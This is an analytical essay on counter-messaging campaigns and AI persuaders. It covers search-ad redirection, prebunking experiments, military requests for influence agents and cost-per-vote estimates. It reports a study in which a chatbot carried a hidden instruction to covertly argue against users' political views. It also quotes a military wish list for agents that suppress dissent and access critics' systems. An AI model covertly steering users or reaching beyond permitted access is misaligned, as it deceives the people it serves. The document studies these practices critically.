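# What counter-messaging campaigns teach about AI agents as mass persuaders

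## Counter-messaging, and the AI agents now proposed for it

Counter-messaging is organised communication meant to weaken the appeal of someone else's message, or people's belief in it. That message may be a terrorist group's recruitment video, a rumour about a vaccine, a foreign government's propaganda or a run of hateful posts about a minority. States, charities and technology companies have run such campaigns online since the 2000s. More recently, researchers, start-ups and armed forces have begun to hand parts of the work to artificial intelligence, and some of them want AI agents to do most of it. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through many steps (searching, writing, posting, replying) with little human direction. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. An AI persuader is any AI system that someone has instructed to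 change what people think or do. This includes chatbots that argue with one person at a time, even if they are not full agents.

A campaign can meet this definition even if the campaigner is wrong. Satter (2026) recalls in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* that Pentagon psychological operations teams once used fake social media accounts to cast doubt on China's Covid-19 vaccine, despite objections from State Department officials. The World Health Organization had called the vaccine safe and effective. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, the military worried that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to Beijing. This campaign was counter-messaging as much as a charity's answer to a neo-Nazi video is, so whether a campaign works is a separate question from whether anyone should run it.

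### The four forms, and who has used them

A counter-narrative is a message that contradicts or replaces a specific extremist or hostile story. Satter gives an example from 2015, when the US military dropped tens of thousands of cartoon leaflets over Islamic State's area of operations in Syria, showing the group's recruits going into a meat grinder. Practitioners often distinguish "counter" narratives, which attack the extremist story, from "alternative" narratives, which tell a different story that leaves the extremists out. Both try to displace the original story, so one term can cover both.

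Prebunking, or inoculation, means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. An election office might publish a short video weeks before the vote on how a cropped clip can reverse what a candidate said. Debunking means correcting a false claim after it has spread, as when a fact-checker shows that the photograph of "last night's riot" is ten years old. Counterspeech means replying in public to hateful or false posts. For example, when someone writes that refugees get free cars, a volunteer replies with the actual rules, for both the poster and everyone else reading the thread.

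In practice the forms overlap, and the volunteer's reply is also a debunking. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) cites findings that hate speech appears more often with misinformation than with accurate content, though most earlier research on automated replies had treated the two separately.

Campaigns against violent extremism are the best-documented kind of counter-messaging. After the rise of Islamic State, governments and international organisations funded counter-narratives widely, and campaigners spread most of them through social media, according to Reed, Glazzard and Treacy in *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?* (CVE stands for countering violent extremism). They found only 30 evaluation reports from nearly two decades, covering 25 live campaigns worldwide, which they believe are a fraction of the campaigns that were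 run.

States are still keen on counter-messaging. In March 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, signed a cable telling embassies to counter anti-American propaganda. Current and former officials confirmed that the cable is genuine, according to FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Satter reports that Rubio told diplomats to coordinate with the military's psychological operations units and to use X's crowdsourced Community Notes and unspecified AI tools. Klonick (2026), in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, adds that embassies are to recruit local influencers to carry US-funded messages in a way that feels local. These campaigns will be overt only if the influencers disclose who pays them where their followers will see it. Otherwise they will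 be covert, because they will hide or obscure who is behind them.

### From a message to a changed population

However good the message, a campaign changes a population only through three quantities that multiply:

**population effect = reach × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts**

Reach is the share of the intended audience that receives the message. If any factor is close to zero, the others hardly matter.

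An invented example shows how researchers measure the parts. A city wants to weaken a false rumour that a local clinic sells patients' data. It picks half of a list of 20,000 residents at random and pays a social media company to show them a short video. The other half get nothing. The city then asks everyone how firmly they believe the rumour, from 0 to 100.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers vary from person to person. Studies report effects in SDs so that results can be compared even when one study uses a seven-point scale and another a hundred-point scale. If the SD is 20 points, a shift of 0.25 SD is 5 points. If answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 60th percentile.

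Average belief is 50 in the untargeted half and 49 in the targeted half. That one-point difference, or 0.05 SD, is the effect of assignment, also called the intent-to-treat effect. It is the average change among everyone the campaign targeted, whether or not they saw the video. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 targeted residents saw it. If it had no effect on the rest, those 2,000 account for the whole change, so the effect on them is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points, or 0.25 SD. When the city surveys everyone again two months later, the gap has shrunk to 0.4 points. Forty percent of the effect has lasted, and the chain gives 0.2 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.4 points, or 0.02 SD.

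So 0.25, 0.05 and 0.02 SD all correctly describe the same campaign, and a sponsor will be tempted to quote the first.

A simpler method would skip the random draw and compare residents who watched the video with residents who did not. Suppose the watchers average 40 and the targeted residents who missed the video average 51.25. That gap of 11.25 points is more than double the video's real effect, because people willing to sit through a video against a rumour tend to doubt the rumour already. In this example, the watchers would have averaged 45 without the video, so its real effect on them is 5 points. The effect of assignment is smaller than the gap but more reliable, because chance alone decided which half each resident was in.

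The formula ignores people who hear the message second-hand. It also treats the factors as independent, though the people who are easiest to reach may also have the least to change. Averaging over a whole population suits a vaccine rumour better than it suits terrorism, where a campaign might justify itself by turning back a handful of people, too few to show up in any survey. Most laboratory experiments estimate only the middle factor, because the researchers pay participants to read the message and so reach nearly all of them.

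### What campaigns count

Output measures count the posts and broadcasts a campaign put out and the views they received. Response measures count visible reactions such as clicks, shares and replies. Outcome measures track the change in belief or behaviour that the campaign sought. The first two are easy to collect because platforms supply them automatically, but they are also easy to misread. An angry reply counts as engagement, and a "view" can be a few seconds of a video that someone was scrolling past.

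Most of the campaigns that Reed and colleagues reviewed relied on social media metrics, usually together with something like an analysis of comments. None of the evaluations measured a change in behaviour. Military planners make the same distinction between "measures of performance" and "measures of effectiveness". Because outcomes "often lag", as the research organisation RAND notes in a report quoted by The Sociable, planners who need numbers quickly will count posts instead.

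Experiments with AI persuaders do better here, since nearly all of them measure belief. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that the measure is still narrow because the typical study surveys people just before and just after a single session. Their definition of persuasion would include changed behaviour, lasting revision of a belief, and new habits of looking for information. In terms of the chain, the typical study provides a good deal of evidence about the effect on those reached, but little about the share of that effect that lasts.

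A campaign can also backfire, meaning that it changes belief or behaviour in the direction opposite to the one intended. A subtler failure is to make people more sceptical without improving their discernment, the ability to tell true or fair content from false or manipulative content. Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. A warning that lowers belief in the false headlines to 30% and leaves belief in the true ones unchanged has improved discernment. If belief in the true headlines also falls to 60%, the gap is still 30 points, and the campaign has produced general distrust, which is lower belief in all content, true as well as false. Evaluators who measured only belief in false headlines would find the same improvement in both cases.

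### Four designs for AI

Proposals to use AI for counter-messaging differ mainly in who interacts with the AI, and in whether that person knows they are talking to an AI and agreed to it.

In the most cautious design, AI drafts messages for people to check. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing* collected the guidelines that charities and fact-checkers follow when they answer hate and falsehood, along with more than 2,000 fact-checking articles and 280 charity reports, and gave this material to a commercial language model to write replies. In one setting, the model followed the charities' advice and drew on their reports against stereotypes. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) uses agents to write a message and then improve it, and other researchers have had models write prebunks. The US Army already teaches a version of this. Rayno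 (2026), in *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class*, describes an April 2026 session at Fort Dix, New Jersey, on using the military's own AI platform to write news articles quickly and counter enemy narratives.

*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model relying only on its training may make unsupported claims, and may copy the hostility in a hostile thread. The survey concludes that human experts remain indispensable for ambiguous, culturally sensitive or high-stakes cases. But human review limits how many replies can be sent. If reading a draft takes thirty seconds, one person can review 120 replies an hour. That is far more than anyone could write, but a large platform would need many more.

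A second design is a disclosed chatbot that people choose to talk to. The best-known example is DebunkBot, which argues with believers in conspiracy theories about the theory they name. Wardle and colleagues explain how this differs from earlier interactive tools such as the "Fake News" game, where a fixed decision tree limits the possible responses. Researchers give a chatbot about a paragraph of instructions, and the model generates everything else in reply to what the person says, so no two conversations are alike. This tailors the argument to each person, but the researchers lose control over it because nobody has read it before the user does.

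One product in development falls between a chatbot that people choose and an assistant that intervenes unasked. ThroughLine is a New Zealand start-up that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to connect distressed chatbot users with helplines. It is exploring a similar service for users who show signs of violent extremism, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referral to human services. Users would be sent to it because of what they had typed, without having looked for a deradicalisation service. In April 2026 it was in testing, with no release date, and the founder, Elliot Taylor, had not decided whether it would ever alert the authorities. Taylor argues that the usual alternative, in which the AI shuts the conversation down, is worse because nobody knows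 that it happened and the person may still have no support.

Whoever controls an assistant can also instruct it to influence users' opinions, unasked, while it helps them with something else, such as a recipe or a tax form. The clearest example so far is an experiment in which researchers had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' political views. There is no sharp boundary between this and ordinary safety behaviour, because every general-purpose chatbot has to respond somehow when a user starts to praise a massacre. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, announces a benchmark for testing how chatbots handle such conversations. Few people would object to an assistant that declines to encourage the user. Having it raise immigration during a tax question is different, though the same software may do both.

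In the most ambitious design, agents read public discussions, decide which to join, and write and post the replies. EvoCorps, a research system, uses a team of agents to calm polarised arguments in this way. Outside research, the reported users mostly run the kind of influence campaigns that counter-messaging is meant to oppose. The Intercept, citing The New York Times, reports that the Chinese company GoLaxy can quickly generate posts that back Beijing's positions and answer opposing arguments, and that it has run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In *Autonomous Narrative Warfare*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) write more generally that agentic systems already work with increasing autonomy in influence operations.

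### What US Special Operations Command asked for

The most detailed public request for posting agents comes from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees American special forces. In 2025 The Intercept published extracts from a list of technologies that SOCOM hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list probably belongs to SOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2020), a standing invitation for research proposals that gives the same time frame and that the command amended in July 2025. Such an invitation asks companies and universities for short papers describing what they could build, so the list doesn't show that anyone has built these agents.

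SOCOM wants "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" (an LLM is a large language model) to increase the scale of its influence operations. It says military staff cannot keep up with online conversation by hand. It wants the software to collect material from the internet, analyse the situation and answer posts in line with the operation's aims. The software should also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that friendly messages can cite. If people try to discredit the command's messages, it should be able to "access profiles, networks, and systems" belonging to them and use what it finds to send them a more targeted message. Before running a campaign, planners would rehearse it on simulated individuals and groups, and eventually on models of entire societies.

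Part of this is recognisable as counterspeech at scale, but other parts go well beyond it. It is unclear from the published wording whether "suppress" means out-arguing people, drowning them out or getting their posts removed, and "access … systems" could mean anything from reading public profiles to breaking into accounts. The evidence-making item is also odd, because a reader who checks a claim against its source may be checking it against material the same campaign produced.

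SOCOM spokesperson Dan Lessard told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making, and that these operations do not target the American public. The Intercept observed that the open internet makes it hard to guarantee that Americans won't be targeted.

The experts it consulted disagree about whether such a system is needed. William Marcellino of RAND says that China and Russia already run AI-enabled influence efforts at scale, and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that offensive and defensive uses are the same technology, so it is wrong to call the purchase a mitigation. Khlaaf also warns that outsiders can divert an agent's behaviour fairly easily, and that a hijacked campaign would publish things its owners never intended. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council,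 a former Pentagon adviser, doubts that the system will work. Brooking says that staff who rely on a model to understand a country they know little about will probably hear what they want to hear, and that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider". None of them could cite a trial of such a system against a human team, so Marcellino argues from what rivals are doing and Brooking from the poor record of earlier campaigns.

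### The CSIS case for agents, and its guardrails

In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Yayboke makes a more specific argument for agents. He thinks the debate focuses too much on what AI can write. He argues that a message's audience and timing matter as much as its content, and that the internet has split by country and platform into parts that outsiders struggle to see into.

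In his scheme, agents first search for the accounts and outlets that matter in a target country, check one another's work and propose sources for human users to verify. Other agents collect and sort what those sources publish, watch for sudden shifts and give commanders a digest with options for when and where to release a message. Agents can also write the message, but this comes last and he gives it only one sentence. Most of the plan is research assistance for human campaigners, with public posting as an optional final step.

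Yayboke's guardrails say that the United States should not use these tools at home and that AI-enabled content should never encourage, condone or excuse harm to civilians. Operators should simulate outcomes beforehand to catch such risks, and humans must hold several points of control along the way. He also writes that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who show no restraint. His guardrails don't require an agent to disclose that it is a machine or who sent it, so a covert campaign could satisfy all of them. Yayboke argues from plausibility and presents no test results. He is also chief operating officer of an AI company, FilterLabs.AI, which may give him a commercial interest in the conclusion.

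### What the agents are meant to add

Advocates claim that AI agents are cheaper and faster than human campaigns, tailor messages more closely, and have unlimited patience. These claims fit some designs better than others.

Cost and speed are the main selling points of drafting tools and posting agents. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), a summary based on expert interviews and a workshop, expects faster operations, better content and larger campaigns. It calls AI "a tool, not the answer" and says it multiplies influence staff's existing ability to write messages, study audiences and answer hostile narratives, without necessarily adding new abilities.

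Chatbots have the advantage in tailoring and patience. Unlike a program, a volunteer who has answered the same claim forty times gets short with the next person. Taylor of ThroughLine adds that people in distress tend to type things they would be too embarrassed to say to another person. A chatbot could therefore respond to what someone actually believes, while people who make posters or videos have to guess.

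These advantages help with some factors in the chain more than others. Cheap, fast writing raises output but not necessarily reach, because platforms still decide what to show and people still decide what to read. Brooking gives the example of a network of fake Twitter and Facebook accounts run by US Central Command, which researchers uncovered in 2022. The network promoted bogus news articles but failed to gain traction on either platform, and producing articles faster would not obviously have helped. Tailoring and patience act on the middle factor, the effect on the people reached, for which there is the most experimental evidence.

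The proposals all give little attention to how much of the effect lasts. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, comes closest to addressing this when he tells Reuters that the success of ThroughLine's tool may depend on how good the follow-up is and on the services it sends people to. An assistant that steers its users unasked would have a more direct way to make the effect last, since the same people come back to it day after day and it can return to the subject each time.

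## Reaching the people a campaign is meant for

Most counter-messaging campaigns have to find an audience, whereas an assistant that people use every day already has one. Many campaigns first go wrong at this step, because the people who most need a correction seldom look for it. Someone who thinks there is a plot to replace white Canadians doesn't search for reasons to doubt it. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, note that fact checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Impact of Counter Narratives* (2016), which describes three trial campaigns, likewise reports that aiming counter-narratives at people at risk has proved difficult.

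*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found no stated target audience for eight of 25 live campaigns, so nobody can calculate the reach of those eight.

Platforms are the other obstacle. An advertiser can describe an audience or upload a list of accounts, but the platform decides who sees the ad and rarely tells outsiders what those people did next. Most campaigners don't have a platform as a partner, but *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes charities that worked with Facebook to run randomised tests on people engaging with Islamist extremist content.

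### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method is the best-known attempt to get around both obstacles. It offers other content to people who search for extremist material. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, and Moonshot, a British firm that works against violent extremism, piloted it in 2015 and 2016. Moonshot has since used it in over 39 countries, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method (TRM)* (2023), an entry in an EU collection of prevention practices.

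A campaign starts with a list of search terms. For a 2019 campaign in the United States, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, used 17,134 terms related to white supremacism and 85,327 related to Islamist extremism. They left out terms that suggested only curiosity. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* gives the example of *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel. Searching for the title alone would not trigger an ad, but searching for "Turner Diaries PDF" would, because that person presumably wants to read the book, though they could be a student researching an essay.

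The campaigners then buy Google ads that appear when someone searches for those terms. The ads sit above the ordinary search results, which don't change. Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada* (2021) shows an ad that a Canadian might see after searching for "Prepare for race war". It reads "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?" and includes a YouTube address.

Clicking the ad opens a playlist of existing videos, mostly made by other people. They include former extremists describing why they left and clerics arguing against violence. The early playlists had ambiguous titles such as "The Truth About Jihad". Moonshot came to think that people leave when a video differs too much from what they were looking for, so after 2018 it tried to match videos more closely to searches, for instance offering music to people who had searched for neo-Nazi bands. YouTube also built a version into its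 own search, which shows a playlist of debunking videos when someone types certain keywords.

The Intercept's *Google Program to Deradicalize Jihadis Will Be Used for Right-Wing American Extremists* (2016) reports that the pilot covered 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video over eight weeks. The later campaigns were much smaller. In the United States, Google showed the ads over 200,000 times in about six months, which led to roughly 4,500 clicks and 6,000 minutes of viewing. In Canada, 171,382 showings over 13 months led to 2,583 clicks and 58 hours of viewing. Both campaigns averaged about 80 seconds of video per click. The number of people who saw the ads is unknown, because one person who searches ten times can account for ten showings.

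Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) summarises Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein's RAND evaluation of an earlier deployment. People clicked on 3.2% of the ads against jihadist content and 2.2% of those against far-right content, compared with an average of 3.2% for all online ads. In The Independent's *Google's battle to stop Isis from recruiting online*, Jigsaw's Yasmin Green said the pilot's ads drew 70% more clicks than other ads on the same searches. In Canada the rate was only 1.5%. Still, people looking for extremist material click on these ads at roughly the ordinary rate, which was not obvious beforehand.

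The evaluations don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The people who ran the American campaign admit that they don't know, and that some viewers may have been "hate watching". One implementer told On the Media's *Redirecting Extremism's Recruits* that a small follow-up suggested people engaged less with ISIS material afterwards. The implementer also said that in other campaigns, viewers' later searches had differed slightly from those of non-viewers. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because people who click on such an ad may already be losing interest in the movement.

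The same implementer also makes the more modest argument that someone watching a three-minute counter-video isn't watching ISIS propaganda during that time. That may be true, but the original search results are one click away when the video ends, and watch time doesn't measure whether the viewer goes back to them.

An increase in clicks or views can also be misleading. After a gunman killed shoppers in El Paso in August 2019, searches for white supremacist material jumped. Google showed the related ads 104% more often, but clicks rose by only 59%, so the share of ads shown that led to a click fell by about a fifth. The implementers still concluded that the appetite for opposing content had outgrown the demand for extremist content, because viewing of one playlist rose by 224%.

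In Canada, Moonshot tried more closely targeted ads and playlists, but viewing did not increase significantly. A longer list of search terms helped most. A language model could probably extend such a list cheaply, in many languages, and this seems a better use for it here than polishing the ads. Also in Canada, people searching for far-right music clicked on only 0.33% of the ads, but viewers watched the music playlists for 104 seconds, compared with an average of 66. A campaigner who optimises for clicks may therefore drop an audience that can be hard to reach but attentive once reached.

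Helmus and Klein suggested adding a phone number or a link to a counsellor, which would help viewers and give evaluators a better measure than watch time. Practice has moved in that direction. Public Safety Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a project in which Moonshot provides online support to far-right and incel audiences in five provinces (incels are men in a misogynist online subculture who blame women for their lack of a partner). The government extended the project to November 2026 and raised its funding to about $2.4 million.

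### Two field studies on Twitter/X

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested whether a message changes what people do on social media by running experiments on Twitter (now X), where they could read the posts people wrote afterwards. The message was a 30-second prebunking video about emotional manipulation, which had helped viewers in earlier experiments tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

To find people who might need the prebunking video, the team started with 4,963 accounts that had posted at least one tweet classified as misinformation on Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme. They collected recent followers of those accounts and removed likely bots and accounts with 100 followers or fewer, which left 967,640 accounts. Following someone who once posted something false is a weak sign of needing the video, but outsiders have few better ones. The team then paid for two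 rounds of ads, in September 2021 and September 2022, and assigned some accounts to the prebunking video and others to a clip of about the same length on children's learning.

Twitter's targeting rules undid much of this. For privacy reasons, the platform applied "fuzzy matching" to uploaded lists, which Roozenbeek and colleagues describe in two ways. In their methods section, they say Twitter targeted a random 30% of the accounts on the list. In their discussion, they say 30% of the people targeted were on the list and the other 70% were users Twitter had matched to it. They also count about one ad showing for every four accounts. Multiplying a quarter by 30% gives their estimate that at most 7.5% of the intended audience saw the video. The multiplication makes more sense under the second description, because most of the ads would then have gone to people who weren't on the list. Under either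 description, the researchers couldn't tell which accounts had seen the video.

Neither study detected a change in posting. In the first, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites. In the second, the groups did not differ consistently in how much anger, fear or sadness they expressed. A follow-up survey on spotting manipulation drew only 68 valid responses.

The team then reanalysed the second study over different time windows, comparing how much each group had changed from before the ads to after. Over the whole period, the groups differed significantly on most emotions. When the team compared only the day before the launch with the day after, some emotions rose and others fell, in no sensible pattern. With an hour on either side, the differences almost disappeared. Another statistical method found slight increases in angry and sad retweets, whereas the first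 had suggested decreases. Anyone who picked a single window after seeing the data could have reported a success or a backfire. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide in advance how long they expect an effect to last, and they criticise earlier field studies for choosing their windows arbitrarily.

Low exposure makes an effect very hard to find:

**effect of assignment = 0.075 × effect on those reached**

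Any effect the video had on its viewers appears about 13 times smaller in the full comparison, because 1 divided by 0.075 is 13.3. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so an effect 13.3 times smaller requires about 178 times as many people (13.3 squared).

Suppose the video changes its viewers by 0.2 standard deviations (SD). If everyone assigned to it watches, an experiment needs about 400 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the change. If only 7.5% watch, the average effect across everyone assigned falls to 0.015 SD, and the experiment needs about 71,000 people per group.

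Twitter could target about 155,000 accounts in each group of the second study. That seems like enough, assuming that every account was measured cleanly and that nobody in the control group saw the prebunking video. But because of fuzzy matching, some of the control group may have seen it. The measurements were also not clean, because few people post links to unreliable sites, software had to estimate the emotion in each tweet, and earlier work suggests that this video's effect fades within 48 hours. The null result is therefore poor evidence that the video failed. Roozenbeek and colleagues call it a problem of delivery and decline to claim a "true null". A final follow-up might have helped, but they couldn't run it because the money left in their advertising account disappeared overnight.

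They also give a reason to expect little change in sharing even if the videos reached everyone they were meant for. Only a minority of users share misinformation, and most of those seem to do it out of partisanship or habit. A video can reduce sharing only among people who share misinformation by mistake, watch to the end, and then see a misleading post before the lesson wears off. The studies can't separate this explanation from the failure of delivery. A video could also make people better at ignoring manipulative posts without changing what they share, and these experiments would not have detected that improvement.

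### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A campaign can get around a platform's restrictions by running its own platform. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants. Those who stayed were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

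After participants had used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

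Velez and colleagues chose UBI to make persuasion easy, since few Americans hold firm views on it and it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen a mention of UBI. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and suggested economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

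The stealth instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 SD across everyone assigned to it, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the overt conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of stealth shifted them by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

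How much of this gap is due to reach? Some mentions of UBI did not argue the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who heard that side argued at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by that share gives an effect on those reached of 0.068 SD, and the chain runs:

**0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.034 SD** (apart from rounding)

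Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the effect, to 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Most of the gap comes from the message itself. The passages naming UBI in a typical stealth conversation totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the overt one.

Repeating the message didn't help either. Using conversations from before the experiment, Velez and colleagues predicted who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further. This counts against the idea that small nudges from an assistant people use daily add up. Each nudge may wear off before the next. People who'd had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey showed a larger effect, 0.099 SD, but the researchers looked at this group only afterwards, and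 its members had in effect selected themselves.

The models themselves could persuade. In a separate test with paid survey participants, one conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with one of the two models and 0.82 SD with the other. In another test, participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to defend it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. A chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently persuade people when they are already discussing the relevant subject.

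### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to think their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. These differences are small, around 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The stealth group didn't trust the chatbot measurably less or send it fewer messages, but they were being paid to keep talking, so it was hard to tell whether people would otherwise have quit. Velez and colleagues suggest that a company that tried this would alienate some customers, and that arguing more forcefully would make the effort easier to detect.

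Participants recognised that the overt chatbot was trying to persuade them, rating it 1.55 SD higher on this than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but it still changed their minds. Evidently, people can be persuaded within one conversation even when they notice the attempt, though they might not come back for a second.

Velez and colleagues think some features of their design made stealth persuasion look more effective than it would usually be. They would expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Unlike ordinary users, participants were also paid to chat and were shown suggestions chosen to bring up economics. Other features may have weakened the effect. The researchers gave the models a deliberately gentle instruction and did not train them to be more persuasive, though a determined company could. Participants had used the service for only four weeks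 before the persuasion began, and they knew the study might expose them to it.

Another reason for caution about the tenfold gap is that the survey measured the overt effect right after the conversation, when some of the stealth messages were already weeks old. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD lasted. In other trials of AI dialogue, effects have lasted for weeks, though they usually shrank.

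A counter-messaging campaign would often have fewer chances to bring up its subject than this one. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service and everyday money and work in another 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3%. A chatbot could instead wait for users to raise the subject, much as the Redirect Method depends on a search. It would then reach fewer people, and Velez and colleagues warn that those who bring up politics are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

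### What it costs to start a conversation

One overt conversation had an effect of 0.36, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert instructions. A campaign would therefore need only about 9% of users to accept an overt conversation (0.034 / 0.36) to match the effect of giving covert instructions to all of them, if the people who accept move as much as paid participants do. They might move less, since paid participants have a reason to sit through an argument they dislike.

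Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had already studied what it takes to get people into such conversations. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps: voters must receive a message before they can accept it. In their survey experiments, a chatbot and a video by a human advocate were about equally good at getting people to accept the message. A month later, each had raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points.

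For the first step they bought ads from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Ads that simply invited people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty changes a vote, that is $74 per vote. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting from a panel of paid survey participants lowered it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuasion by video ads costs $100 per vote.

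That ranking depends heavily on how much of the video's laboratory effect survives outside the lab. People watch a YouTube ad less attentively than a video that a researcher pays them to watch, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate the share that would remain. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, and assumed no loss at all for the chatbot. With the median, the video costs about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did. They also tested models from 2024 and early 2025. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per vote, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to click on the ad.

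Reaching enough people is the harder problem for the chatbot. The panel has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would change about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages in a conversation. That is 0.9%, a tenth of the 9% who would need to take part to match the stealth chatbot. At that rate, an open invitation to a whole population would move average attitudes by about 0.003 SD, even if everyone who accepted moved by the full 0.36 SD.

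So the overt conversation persuades far better, but a campaign that has to recruit people through ads could still have less effect across a population than a hidden instruction in an assistant people already use. A company with such an assistant could openly invite its users to the conversation without buying ads, but neither study measured how many would accept.

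## Counter-narratives against violent extremism

A message that reaches the right people still has to change what they think. Campaigns against terrorist recruitment are a good place to look for evidence that messages can do this, because governments and charities have run many of them and researchers have tested similar messages in the laboratory.

### How a counter-narrative is supposed to work

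Extremist stories vary a great deal, but Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* that they all claim the group can reach its goal only through violence against some other group. A recruiter for Islamic State might tell a young man that Muslims everywhere are under attack, that a new caliphate will protect them and give him a place, and that it needs him to fight. That story has a grievance, a goal and a means. Counter-narratives usually target the means, with arguments that the violence is wrong or won't achieve what the recruiter promises.

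Campaigners first have to work out which story their audience believes, which is easy to get wrong. *Strategic Communications* (McFadden, 2017), a thesis on the US State Department's efforts against Islamic State, cites the researcher Charlie Winter, who found six themes in the group's propaganda: brutality, mercy, victimhood, belonging, military strength and an apocalyptic utopia. A video proving that Islamic State is cruel may do little to dissuade someone who wants to belong and already accepts the cruelty.

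Campaigns also have to choose a messenger, and the people an audience would believe (a former fighter, a cleric, a relative) often don't have the budget. Many campaigns use former members of extremist groups. In their review of 25 live campaigns, Treacy and colleagues report that viewers mostly found these speakers authentic, though some thought them stupid, weak or not really sorry.

A messenger can contradict the extremist story or offer a different one. Direct contradiction has a mixed record. In a study that Carthy and colleagues describe, Taber and Lodge gave people arguments for and against policies such as gun control. People accepted the arguments that suited them and looked for flaws in the others. A story may avoid this, because people absorbed in a story argue back less. That is one reason to film a former fighter describing life in Islamic State rather than publish a list of the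 group's theological errors.

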